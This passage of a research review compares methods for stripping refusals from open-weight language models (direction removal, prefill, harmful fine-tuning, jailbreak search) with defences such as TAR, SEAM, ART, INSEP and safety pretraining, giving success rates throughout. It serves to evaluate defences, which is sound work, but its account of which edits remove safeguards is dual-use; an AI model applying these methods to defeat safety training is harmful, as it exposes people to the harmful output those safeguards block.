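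Young corrected one of the direction-based methods for this effect and reran it on all four models. Refusals fell by a further 4.2 points in Gemma-2-27B and 19.9 in Gemma-4-31B, and by 3.1 points in OLMo-2-32B and 7.5 in Olmo-3.1-32B. The correction lowered refusals more in the newer model of each pair, so the uncorrected method had exaggerated how much more resistant the newer models were. But the effect explains little of the gap between the two OLMo models, which narrowed only from 61.4 to 57.0 points.

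The corrected edit also lowered Gemma-4-31B's average score on the ability tests by 21.4 points, probably because of the way the method changes the weights. The optimisation-based edit removed nearly all of the same model's refusals and lowered the average by only about 2 points, which is evidence against the refusals being entangled with the model's other abilities.

Architecture does affect removal here, much as Liu and colleagues proposed when their edit to individual neurons had no effect on Gemma-2-9B. The protection fails against an edit that accounts for the normalisation or does not depend on a direction. The normalisation also can't explain the gap between the two small Qwen models, which do not normalise their outputs in this way.

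### Edits that left fewer refusals

Editors can reach lower refusal rates than those in the study. Young also tested eight edited models published by others, all based on the larger models. Four refused fewer requests than the study's best edit of the same model. A public version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4 per cent of requests, compared with 14.0 per cent for the study's best, and a public version of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7 per cent, compared with 10.8. Their average ability scores were within about a point of the originals.

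These public edits had changed the models' ordinary replies somewhat more than the study's limit tended to allow, but evidently without much harm. The limit made the comparison between models fair, but it also restricted how much the edits could reduce refusals. Young tested no public edits of Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen3.5-4B. Given the results for the larger models, the 18 per cent of requests that Qwen3.5-4B still refused is probably the most it would refuse after a determined effort to remove its refusals, and the figure may be lower.

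### Other comparisons between releases

Resistance to hostile prompts has not improved steadily across releases either. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an automated search to develop jailbreaks against one model from each generation of Gemma. The attack success rate was 21.3 per cent for the first-generation Gemma 7B, 19.0 for Gemma 2 9B, 33.7 for Gemma 3 12B and 12.3 for Gemma 4 31B.

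Each model is larger than the one before, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a new generation from the effect of size. Mitra ran the search only three times per model, too few for a firm statistical conclusion, although Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run. Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images, and Mitra suggests this change may have disrupted its safety training. Gemma 4 also accepts images and did best of the four, so accepting images does not by itself make a model less safe.

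The jailbreaks developed against earlier models worked on Gemma 4 only 1.4 to 2.8 per cent of the time, far less often than those developed against Gemma 4 itself. Testing a new release with old jailbreaks can therefore make it look much safer than it is, as can testing it with an old removal method.

In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) applied one direction-based method to 24 models with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They found that the loss of refusals was more closely related to the type of safety training, and to whether the model was dense or a mixture of experts, than to size. They work for Cracken AI, which wants models without refusals for authorised security testing, and they counted refusals with 31 phrase patterns. Their results include an exception: Qwen3-8B lost up to 38.9 points of refusal and Qwen3-14B only 1.4, although they list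 the same type of safety training for both.

### Whether judges can be trusted on edited models

All these figures depend on recognising a refusal, and editing a model makes that harder. Young compared WildGuard's verdicts with a search for 33 stock phrases and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

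A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For the edited versions of the two small Qwen models, the phrase search found refusals in 33.3 per cent of replies and WildGuard in 29.1 per cent. The two methods classified only 71.1 per cent of replies the same way, although their totals were similar. Two independent methods with these totals would agree on 57.0 per cent of replies by chance, so kappa is (0.711 − 0.570) / (1 − 0.570), or about 0.33.

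Kappa was 0.73 for the ten unedited models in the study but fell to 0.40 for the edited versions of the larger models. Two language-model judges, WildGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, agreed much better, with a kappa of 0.90 before editing and 0.82 after.

Over whole replies, the phrase search counted 8.4 points more refusals than WildGuard did, although Young had expected it to miss refusals in edited models. Edited models often give a long answer and add a warning or disclaimer towards the end, which the search counts as a refusal. When the search covered only the first 100 tokens of each reply, the average gap almost vanished, but for a typical model the two methods still differed by 7 points, with either one higher.

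Judges also differ in which replies they label harmful. Of the replies from the larger edited models that WildGuard did not classify as refusals, the HarmBench classifier labelled 75.1 per cent harmful and WildGuard labelled 55.8 per cent harmful. The first version of Mitra's study counted every non-refusal as a successful attack. The revised version also requires harmful content, and its success rates are a half to a third of the original ones. But of 46 replies that Mitra's judge had labelled harmful, a larger judge gave the same label to only 34.

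Close agreement between automatic judges doesn't prove that they are right, because they may make the same mistakes. In Young's study, nobody checked the verdicts by hand. Two of the studies of unusual designs included such checks, with mixed results. Bosco and Srinivasan found that Llama Guard 3 matched the consensus of human raters on 94.8 per cent of 97 replies, a kappa of 0.90. But it overcounted harm in RWKV-6 after they removed a random direction. It classified the model's answers to 32.3 per cent of requests as harmful, and the raters found far fewer. RWKV-6's refusals are therefore probably less sensitive to random disturbances than that figure suggested.

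Marbut and colleagues found weaker agreement between people and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which judged the replies of their altered mixture-of-experts models. The two agreed 84.5 per cent of the time on whether a reply was a full harmful answer (kappa 0.62). Their most common disagreement was over whether a reply gave a full answer or no real answer.

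## Llama-3.1-8B with added protection against tampering

Developers design ordinary safety training to withstand hostile prompts, not changes to the weights, so it is not surprising that editing the weights removed most refusals from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B. Several research teams have tried to train refusals that survive tampering. Two of the best-known methods aim to stop attackers from removing the refusals by fine-tuning. In 2026, three researchers applied both to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and then attacked it without fine-tuning.

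### Two defences against harmful fine-tuning

One defence makes the attack part of the training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call it TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. They start with a model that already refuses. At each step they fine-tune a copy of it on harmful examples, measure how unsafe the copy becomes, and adjust the original so that the same attack would do less damage. They are looking for weights θ that minimise

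a × harm(attack(θ)) + b × lost ability(θ)

Here a and b set the balance between the two aims, and the harm is an average over many simulated attacks. The second term is necessary because a developer could otherwise make any model resistant by overwriting its weights with noise, which would make the model useless.

The choice of harm measure mattered. In a version meant to block knowledge about weapons, Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to make the attacker's training error as large as possible, but the error rose sharply for the attacker's first few steps and then fell back. Pushing the copy towards near-random predictions instead worked for the attacker's whole run. For refusals, they trained the attacked copy to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. They report that their safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, in tests with up to 26 different attacks, but they considered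 only attackers who fine-tune.

*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) proposes SEAM, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Fine-tuning moves the weights against the gradient of the error. SEAM trains the model until the gradients for harmful and ordinary answers point in opposite directions, so a step that improves one kind of answer worsens the other.

Suppose a model had only two weights. The gradient of its error on harmful answers is (1, 0), and the gradient of its error on ordinary answers is (−0.8, 0.6). An attacker who takes a step of size 0.1 to reduce the error on harmful answers moves the weights by (−0.1, 0). This raises the error on ordinary answers by (−0.8) × (−0.1) + 0.6 × 0 = 0.08. If the gradient for ordinary answers were (0.8, 0.6), the same step would reduce that error by 0.08.

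Both defences depend on the attacker using gradients, which an attacker does not need in order to remove a refusal direction or write the start of the model's reply.

### Attacks that need no training

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried both of these attacks on Llama models of three sizes. The 8B model is Llama-3.1 and the smaller ones are Llama-3.2. The table gives the share of BeaverTails requests that received a harmful answer, according to the HarmBench classifier.

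| Model and protection (Kuo and colleagues) | No attack | Prefill | Direction removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, none added | 15% | 30% | 68% | 80% |
| 1B, SEAM | 5% | 14% | 38% | 61% |
| 1B, TAR | 4% | 3% | 16% | 11% |
| 3B, none added | 16% | 37% | 59% | 89% |
| 3B, SEAM | 3% | 20% | 41% | 80% |
| 3B, TAR | 6% | 3% | 22% | 13% |
| 8B, none added | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| 8B, SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
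| 8B, TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

SEAM made the 8B model refuse more when nobody attacked it, but removing a direction still raised harmful answers from 2 to 73 per cent. With TAR, the rise was much smaller, from 5 to 26 per cent, but its advantage depends on the model. In the same test on small models from other families, Gemma-3-1B with TAR gave harmful answers to 76 per cent of requests after removal, and a Qwen model with TAR did so for 26 per cent.

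Prefill was the weaker attack, and without TAR it worked better on the 1B and 3B models than on the 8B model. But Kuo and colleagues used the same generic, agreeable opening for every request, and the harmful openings that Bach and colleagues used worked far more often on Llama-3.1-8B. The low prefill figures for TAR and SEAM are therefore weak evidence of how well the protected models would resist a more effective opening.

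### Up to 96 attempts at each request

Kuo and colleagues tested 96 versions of the edit on the 8B model, 84 on the 3B and 48 on the 1B, varying which layer they edited and how strongly. They counted a request as broken if any version answered it harmfully, so the removal figures can be higher than the success rate of any single version.

Counting this way can make a weak attack look strong. If each of 96 attempts had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95⁹⁶, or about 99 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, but the effect is still large. One version chosen at random produced harmful answers to only 4 per cent of BeaverTails requests with SEAM and 5 per cent with TAR. Each extra reply also adds a chance that the judge will label a harmless answer harmful.

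An attacker would not choose a version at random, so Kuo and colleagues also tested all of them on separate requests and picked the most promising. SEAM failed against this single edit, with harmful answers to 58 per cent of requests. With TAR, the edit produced harmful answers to only 6 per cent, barely more than with no attack. Ten versions chosen this way raised TAR's figure to 15 per cent.

The number of attempts also helps explain why removal worked on 59 per cent of requests in the unprotected Llama-3.2-3B. The informal replication described earlier had to use the same direction for every request, and it succeeded on only about 15 per cent of requests in that model.

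TAR looks less impressive on other sets of requests. On AdvBench, the best single edit raised harmful answers from 4 to 30 per cent. For the full 96 attempts, the paper gives two inconsistent results on each set, 62 and 68 per cent on AdvBench and 33 and 77 per cent on HarmBench. The 77 per cent figure is more believable than the 33, because ten randomly chosen versions already reached 59 per cent on HarmBench and a search that includes every version should not do worse. Even with no attack, the model answered 29 per cent of HarmBench requests harmfully with TAR, compared with 7 per cent without it.

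The BeaverTails result is not stable either. In another experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Kuo and colleagues used a different judge and a separate set of BeaverTails requests. After removal, the model gave harmful answers to 83 per cent of requests with TAR and 99 per cent without it. TAR helped in both experiments, but not much in the second.

The second experiment also included the attack that TAR and SEAM are supposed to stop. The researchers fine-tuned each model on data that was one-tenth harmful. Afterwards, the model without added protection answered 76.6 per cent of requests harmfully, the one with SEAM 73.4 per cent and the one with TAR 50.4 per cent. A model that had destroyed itself could not have given so many harmful answers, so SEAM did not cause the self-destruction it was designed to cause. Perhaps the harmless nine-tenths of the data preserved the model's ability. *Self-Destructive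 Language Model* mentions attacks that preserve ability as a subject for future work.

### Refusals that explain themselves

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, changed only the example refusals. They suspected that a refusal direction is easy to find because ordinary refusals are short and alike, so they wrote longer ones with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each contains a neutral overview of the topic, followed by a refusal and an explanation of why the request is unethical. The training data combined 4,289 of these refusals with 5,711 ordinary instructions and answers.

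| Requests refused (Abu Shairah and colleagues) | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100.0% | 20.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, extended refusals | 100.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, extended refusals | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, extended refusals | 100.0% | 96.7% |

Refusal rates fell by less than 10 points in the models with extended refusals and by about 80 in the others. Extended refusals open with an overview of the topic, so a refusal about phishing and one about poisons begin with different words. The result is therefore consistent with Labunets's argument that identical openings help create the refusal direction. However, extended refusals helped far more than varying the openings alone did in Labunets's measurements.

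Refusal also appears to be entangled with general ability. Of the many candidate directions the researchers tried, those that removed more refusals from the retrained models tended to damage exam scores and fluency more. Even the edits in the table lowered MMLU by 4.6 points in Llama-2-7B and 5.2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, though by only 0.5 in Qwen2.5-3B.

The result is less certain than the table suggests. The judge classified replies as safe or unsafe, so an edited model that wrote the harmless overview and then stopped would count as having refused. A second judge, Llama Guard 3, gave similar totals but would make the same error. Abu Shairah and colleagues also removed only one direction at a time. They did not test prefill, removal of several directions or further training, any of which could have succeeded where the single edit failed.

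### Training with the direction removed

A more direct defence is to train the model to refuse while its refusal direction is removed from its activations. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) introduced this method, called ReFAT, mainly to protect against hostile prompts. ReFAT recalculates the direction every four training steps because the direction shifts as the model changes.

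Kuo and colleagues designed a similar defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), after seeing how easily removal defeated SEAM. ART copies the model and edits the copy's weights in the layer where this most increases harmful answers. It then adjusts the original so that the edited copy is less likely to give such answers. In Gemma-3-1B, ART reduced the share of requests on which removal succeeded from 93 to 49 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share fell from 99 to 65 per cent, but ART did nothing against fine-tuning, which still succeeded on 76.8 per cent of requests. A combination of TAR and ART did best overall, with removal succeeding on 67 per cent of requests and fine-tuning on 43 per cent.

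These are substantial improvements, but a model that answers two-thirds of harmful requests after an edit is not safe against deliberate misuse. ReFAT and ART both train the model to withstand the loss of a particular direction, but an attacker can calculate a new one from the finished model.

### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, proposed to spoil the calculation itself. The refusal direction is a difference between two averages, so it is useful to an attacker only if harmful and harmless requests produce clearly different activations along it. The researchers, who work at the bank JPMorgan Chase, measure that difference with

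d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average positions of harmful and harmless requests along the direction, and v₁ and v₂ are their variances, which measure each group's spread. Suppose the averages are 3 and 1 and both variances are 0.25. Then d = 2² / 0.5 = 8, and the groups hardly overlap. If training moves the averages to 2.1 and 2.0 and raises both variances to 1, d falls to 0.1² / 2 = 0.005. The groups now overlap almost completely, and the difference between their averages is mostly noise.

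INSEP trains a model to lower d without changing which requests it refuses. At each step it finds the requests that are still easiest to tell apart and trains on those. It also trains the model to refuse even after its response has opened agreeably, which protects against prefill attacks.

This seems to conflict with the other researchers' explanations for robust refusal, but INSEP makes harmful and harmless requests overlap only along the direction that an attacker would calculate. Kuo and colleagues found that the two groups stayed further apart in the model with TAR than in the one with SEAM, and they suggest that this separation is essential to refusal. Abu Shairah and colleagues explain the success of extended refusals in much the same way. After INSEP training, the attacker's direction separated the groups in Llama-3.2-1B no better than chance, while the best linear classifier still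 had an AUROC of 0.999. Removing the classifier's direction did not bring back harmful answers. Harmful requests were evidently still distinguishable inside the model, but the easily found directions no longer controlled its response to them.

### Seven defences on eight models

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with ReFAT, ART and four other published defences, but not with TAR, SEAM or extended refusals. They attacked the models with prefill and four kinds of weight edit, including an automated search for the most effective edit. Three of the eight models have between 2B and 8B parameters. The table shows the average harm score, from 0 to 1, under whichever attack did the most damage. It omits the eighth model, Qwen3-14B, on which INSEP also did best.

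| Model (Brugere and colleagues) | Harm, no added defence | Harm, INSEP | Harmless requests refused, no added defence | Harmless requests refused, INSEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.83 | 0.15 | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.81 | 0.16 | 4.3% | 11.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.85 | 0.13 | 7.9% | 9.6% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 | 0.17 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.56 | 0.10 | 4.6% | 9.4% |
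| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.84 | 0.05 | 10.3% | 21.7% |

INSEP greatly reduced harm in every model, but it worked least well on Mistral-7B. Size does not explain this, since INSEP worked better on both smaller and larger models. The experiment also does not show whether Mistral's architecture or its earlier training was responsible.

Low harm alone can be misleading, because a broken model is also harmless. One of the competing defences reduced the harm score of Llama-3.2-1B to 0.003 by making it refuse more than 85 per cent of harmless requests. ART often made the same model plead that it did not understand the question. Brugere and colleagues therefore ranked the defences by a combined score:

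score = (1 − average harm) × lowest quality measure × share of MMLU score kept

The quality measures are the share of replies that make sense, the share that address the question and the share of harmless requests that the model does not refuse. For INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B, average harm was 0.075, the lowest quality measure was 0.936 and MMLU did not fall, so the score is (1 − 0.075) × 0.936 × 1, or about 0.87. Averaged over the eight models, INSEP scored 0.80, ART 0.56, the undefended models 0.47 and ReFAT 0.39. ReFAT scored lowest because its models gave more harmful answers after the attacks than the undefended models did.

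Part of INSEP's lead may come from the settings, because all the defences ran with their defaults. When the researchers searched for better settings on Qwen2.5-7B, one competitor's score rose from 0.46 to 0.76, still below INSEP's 0.86 with default settings. Training Qwen2.5-7B without the overlap part of the method raised the harm score after plain removal of the direction from 0.05 to 0.43, which is good evidence that overlap is what protects the model.

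A more serious limitation is that the comparison leaves out fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues treat it as a separate threat and say it does not distinguish between defences because all of them fail against it. In their one small test, 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning gave Llama-3.2-1B a harm score of 0.72 with INSEP and 0.73 without it. That may be a sensible reason to leave fine-tuning out of a ranking, but the omission matters a great deal when judging whether INSEP makes refusal hard to remove, because someone who can edit a model's weights can usually fine-tune it too.

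### Strengthening refusal with an equally small edit

The edit that removes refusal also works in reverse. In *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues describe rank-one safety injection, which changes each matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W' = W + αuwᵀ

Here u is the refusal direction, w is the average row of W and α sets the strength. For a typical input, the added term pushes the layer's output a little further towards refusal. The edit uses only 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and needs no training.

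The edit worked well against hostile prompts. Yi 6B's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 81.3 to 99.5 per cent. On disguised requests from WildJailbreak, the attack success rate fell from 90.7 to 36.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 14.8 to 1.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. The edit also restored refusals to models that other developers had trained not to refuse. One of these, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had refused 65.8 per cent of harmful requests and refused all of them after the edit, although a common set of jailbreaks still worked 82.3 per cent of the time.

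None of this makes refusal harder to remove. The edit adds something only along u, and removing the direction deletes everything along u. Since u has length one, (I − uuᵀ)u = 0, and so

(I − uuᵀ)W' = (I − uuᵀ)W

Removing the original direction from the strengthened model produces exactly the same weights as removing it from the original model. The injection therefore doesn't protect against this attack, but it is useful to people who want a safer model and intend to keep it safe.

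### What protection costs

Shi, Wang and colleagues observe in *EASE* that refusal training often lowers performance on general tasks. The table compares the protections' side effects before any attack. Figures in its last two columns are comparable only within a row, because the studies used different harmless requests. Those for TAR, SEAM and safety injection were ordinary instructions, while those for ART and INSEP sounded dangerous.

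| Protection and model | MMLU, before and after | Harmless requests refused before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0, 47.4 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| SEAM, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0, 63.0 | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| Extended refusals, Llama-2-7B | 47.5, 46.4 | not measured | not measured |
| ART, Qwen2.5-7B | 78.2, 77.7 | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| INSEP, Qwen2.5-7B | 78.2, 78.3 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Safety injection, Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8, 71.9 | 0.0% | 1.0% |

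TAR was the most resistant to tampering of the methods that Kuo and colleagues first tested, but it also reduced the model's capability by far the most. The loss of 20.6 points brings the 8B model close to the level of Llama-2-7B, which few developers would accept. It also makes TAR's resistance harder to interpret, because a less capable model may give fewer answers that a judge rates as harmful.

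Added protection tends to increase refusals of harmless requests most in the smallest models. With TAR, the 1B Llama model refused 5.4 per cent of such requests, more than twice as many as the 8B model. Safety injection raised the refusal rate for Qwen2.5-0.5B from 1.4 to 8.6 per cent. Phi-4 is an exception, because INSEP doubled its refusals of harmless requests even though it is one of the largest models in its comparison.

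### Testing whether protection lasts

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined claims that certain safeguards survive changes to a model's weights. They found that tests of these safeguards easily overstate their durability. Kuo and colleagues cite this work as evidence that simple variations in the fine-tuning can defeat defences like TAR. A model that passes one test of tamper resistance can therefore fail another that changes only a detail of the attack.

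In the newer experiments, measured safety depended on the test. TAR's failure rate under removal was 26 per cent with one judge and set of requests and 83 per cent with another. INSEP reads activations at the last token of the prompt, and when an attacker could choose among the last five tokens, the worst harm score for Llama-3.2-1B rose to 0.33. Training INSEP on all five positions lowered it to 0.13. Undefended Gemma-2-2B had a harm score of only 0.12 after plain removal of a direction, but the automated search reached 0.85.

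Qi and colleagues recommend that researchers limit their claims to precisely defined kinds of attacker. This would make the claims more accurate, but someone who downloads a model can attack it in ways its developer did not have in mind. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly objects to testing fine-tuning alone, since a user can manipulate prompts or activations with much less effort. A convincing test would try removal, prefill and fine-tuning on the same protected model, let the attacker choose the best version of each, and check that the answers make sense. It would also report the results of both the best single edit and many attempts. Kuo and colleagues come closest to this in the variety of attacks, and Brugere and colleagues in checking the quality of the replies.

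An attacker could avoid most of these defences because the researchers added them to models whose original versions anyone can still download. A person who wants Llama-3.1-8B without refusals can edit Meta's version instead of the one with TAR. The defences could matter only if a developer applied them before release and did not also publish an unprotected model of similar ability. Even then, the protected model would still contain the knowledge that an attacker wants. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety will require removing that knowledge, which some developers have tried to do during pretraining.

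## Models made safer during pretraining

TAR, SEAM and INSEP all modify a model after pretraining. Two research teams changed the pretraining text instead. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote and labelled harmful web pages and added examples of refusal, mainly to make a 1.7B model less willing to help with harmful requests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left out text about dual-use biology, which has both medical and military applications, so that their 6.9B models would lack that knowledge even if they were willing to share it.

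### Five changes to the pretraining text

Maini and colleagues followed the pretraining setup of SmolLM2, a small open model from the company Hugging Face. They made five changes to the text:

- Two automatic classifiers scored each web text for harm from 0 to 5, and the researchers used the higher score. Texts that scored 0 went into the training data unchanged.
- Llama-3.1-8B rewrote texts that scored 1 to 3 so that they kept the facts and explained the harm. A page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
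- Texts that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and gives a reason.
- Llama-3.1-8B then turned those dialogues into articles of moral education, which discuss why such acts are wrong.
- The researchers scattered a special warning token through harmful texts and never put it in safe ones.

The warning token helps filter text as the model generates it. At each step, a procedure called safe beam search considers several possible continuations and discards the half after which the model is most likely to produce the warning token.

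Every version of the model then received the same chat training, including ordinary refusal training, after which attacks on any version almost never succeeded. The researchers then trained the models further on school mathematics to see which refusals would last. Each row of the table adds one ingredient to the row above, except the second row, which replaces the unfiltered text.

| Pretraining text (Maini and colleagues) | Attack success after mathematics training |
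|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only texts that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten texts added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Warning tokens added | about 8% |

Filtering alone seems to have made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think that a model with no exposure to harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. But if these models vary between training runs as much as the 1B models that Chang and colleagues studied, a five-point difference could be due to chance, and so could the 5.1-point reduction from moral education. Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, although its reduction is the smallest of the four. The fall from 38.8 to about 8 per cent is much too large for this kind of variation to explain.

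Adding the warning token only during chat training left attack success at about 30 per cent, so introducing the token early helped. Safe beam search, however, is part of the program that runs the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can avoid it by using another program.

Safety pretraining also makes the base model safer, which matters because using the base model is otherwise an easy way around a chat model's refusals. Before any chat training, harmful prompts succeeded 44 per cent of the time on the standard base model and 11 per cent on the safety-pretrained one. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that the best time to start safety interventions depends on the decoding method. Starting at the beginning of pretraining gave the most lasting protection with safe beam search, but with a standard decoding method it was better to wait until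 about a fifth of pretraining was over.

### Removing the refusal direction from each version

Mathematics training weakens refusals unintentionally. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested deliberate removal by taking a refusal direction out of the activations of six of the 1.7B models and four other open models. Each model answered 100 prompts, only 50 of them harmful, before and after the edit.

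The model with the full recipe refused most of the harmful prompts before and after the edit, and it lost the fewest refusals of the six. The version with rewritten text and warning tokens also changed little. The version with rewritten text alone refused more harmful prompts than any other before the edit, but answered many of them afterward. The version pretrained on unfiltered text and the version pretrained on texts that scored 0 also lost refusals.

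Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach, but they did not test this directly. Their closest model was pretrained on unfiltered text and did not learn to refuse until chat training. Adding refusal dialogues to the rewritten pretraining text made the edit less effective, so refusals in pretraining seem to help when combined with rewritten text.

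The study used 50 harmful prompts, so a single answer changes the refusal rate by 2 percentage points, and two models could differ by almost 20 points through chance alone. The study reports no margins of error. Its main judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, agreed closely with human raters about which answers were refusals, but nobody checked whether the answers that weren't refusals were harmful.

The edit may also have been weak. As the paper describes it, the method first subtracts the harmful group's average activation from that group and does the same for the harmless group, then finds the direction in which the remaining activations vary most. The subtraction makes both groups average zero, which removes the difference that Arditi and colleagues used to define the refusal direction. The search might still find something related to refusal, and the edit did work on several models. But it removed no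 refusals from Qwen3-14B, and a model that still refuses after this edit might stop refusing after a better one.

O'Brien and colleagues tested two of Maini and colleagues' chat models with harder attacks, including five passes of training on 3,900 harmful examples. The model pretrained on filtered data resisted this training only slightly better than the standard one. It was much more vulnerable to prompts that contain examples of a model complying. Safety pretraining therefore seems to help against accidental loss of refusals and perhaps against a simple edit, but there is little evidence that it stops someone who trains the model to comply.

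### Leaving dual-use biology out

O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They used the same transformer design for every model and changed only the training text.

Their filter first flagged every document containing at least two entries from a list of 6,178 technical terms. The strong version deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.4 per cent of the documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.4 per cent from a shorter final stage. The weak version did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a classifier checked the flagged documents and kept those that looked harmless, so only 5.0 per cent were removed. In a test, the term list caught about 98 per cent of the target documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged in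 a mixed sample were not about the target subject.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology exam that stands in for knowledge about biological weapons without being seriously dangerous. The exam is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, and three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the choices alone. They removed those 405 questions. They also made a version that shows no list of choices and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Guessing scores about 25 per cent on either version.

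| Model (O'Brien and colleagues) | Biology exam, choices shown | Biology exam, choices hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did little better than guessing when the choices were hidden, but still scored about 10 points above chance when the choices were shown. They therefore either knew something about the subject or found clues in the answers. Practice on almost 99,000 other multiple-choice questions raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by about 2 points each, so the gap between them remained and unfamiliarity with exams doesn't explain it.

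General ability hardly changed, although these models were not strong to begin with. Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.6 per cent on the same biology questions with the choices shown, about 20 points higher than the unfiltered model.

### Retraining, and supplying the missing facts

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on 24,453 scientific papers about the target subject. The training made two passes through the papers, over 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted throughout, under more than ten times as much training as the best defences added after pretraining could withstand. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid those defences but did not improve the filtered models' biology scores.

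An attack on the filtered models' activations raised their scores surprisingly far when the answer choices were shown, but not when they were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack made the models better at taking multiple-choice tests without teaching them any biology.

Filtering gave no protection when the prompt contained the relevant information. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in each prompt. The filtered models did well because they had learned to read scientific text and could get the missing information from the abstract. Circuit breaking, a defence that trains a finished model to scramble its own activations on harmful material, prevented this. But none of the models, with or without circuit breaking, withstood retraining combined with an abstract in the prompt.

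How much this matters depends on where the information comes from. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can already find the right paper may gain little from a model that repeats its contents. A model connected to a search tool could still save that person time finding and understanding the paper.

The team also trained models on deliberately false biology to strengthen the filter. This didn't help, and it often raised exam scores, perhaps because the models still learned the vocabulary from the false texts.

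### Unwilling and unable

Removing a model's refusals makes available the answers it learned but refused to give, but it can't supply facts the model never learned, because removing a direction only subtracts something from the activations. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives an example of such missing knowledge in models of up to 1.8B parameters that learned almost no medicine. When asked about bone cysts, one of these models described them as a type of bacteria.

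Filtering makes a model safer only on the subject that the developer filtered. A model trained without virology can still write malicious code if it learned to program. Many harms need no specialist knowledge, and any model that can write a good letter can write a threatening one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering worked for them and not for Maini and colleagues because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter can find, while rudeness or a readiness to comply with any request can develop from almost any text. This remains a hypothesis, because the two teams used different models, filters and tests.

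A model that lacks knowledge of a subject can still be trained to refuse questions about it, but Rathi and Radford found that how well this works depends on how the pretraining data was filtered. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. Models whose filter removed only medical words and phrases learned this well, and one version refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model. A model whose filter removed whole documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer could therefore add refusals to a filtered model, and if someone removed them, the model would still lack the filtered knowledge.

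### How quickly missing knowledge returns

Fine-tuning can still teach a model a subject that was filtered out of its pretraining data, and follow-up studies disagree about how long this takes. Most of these studies use medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge.

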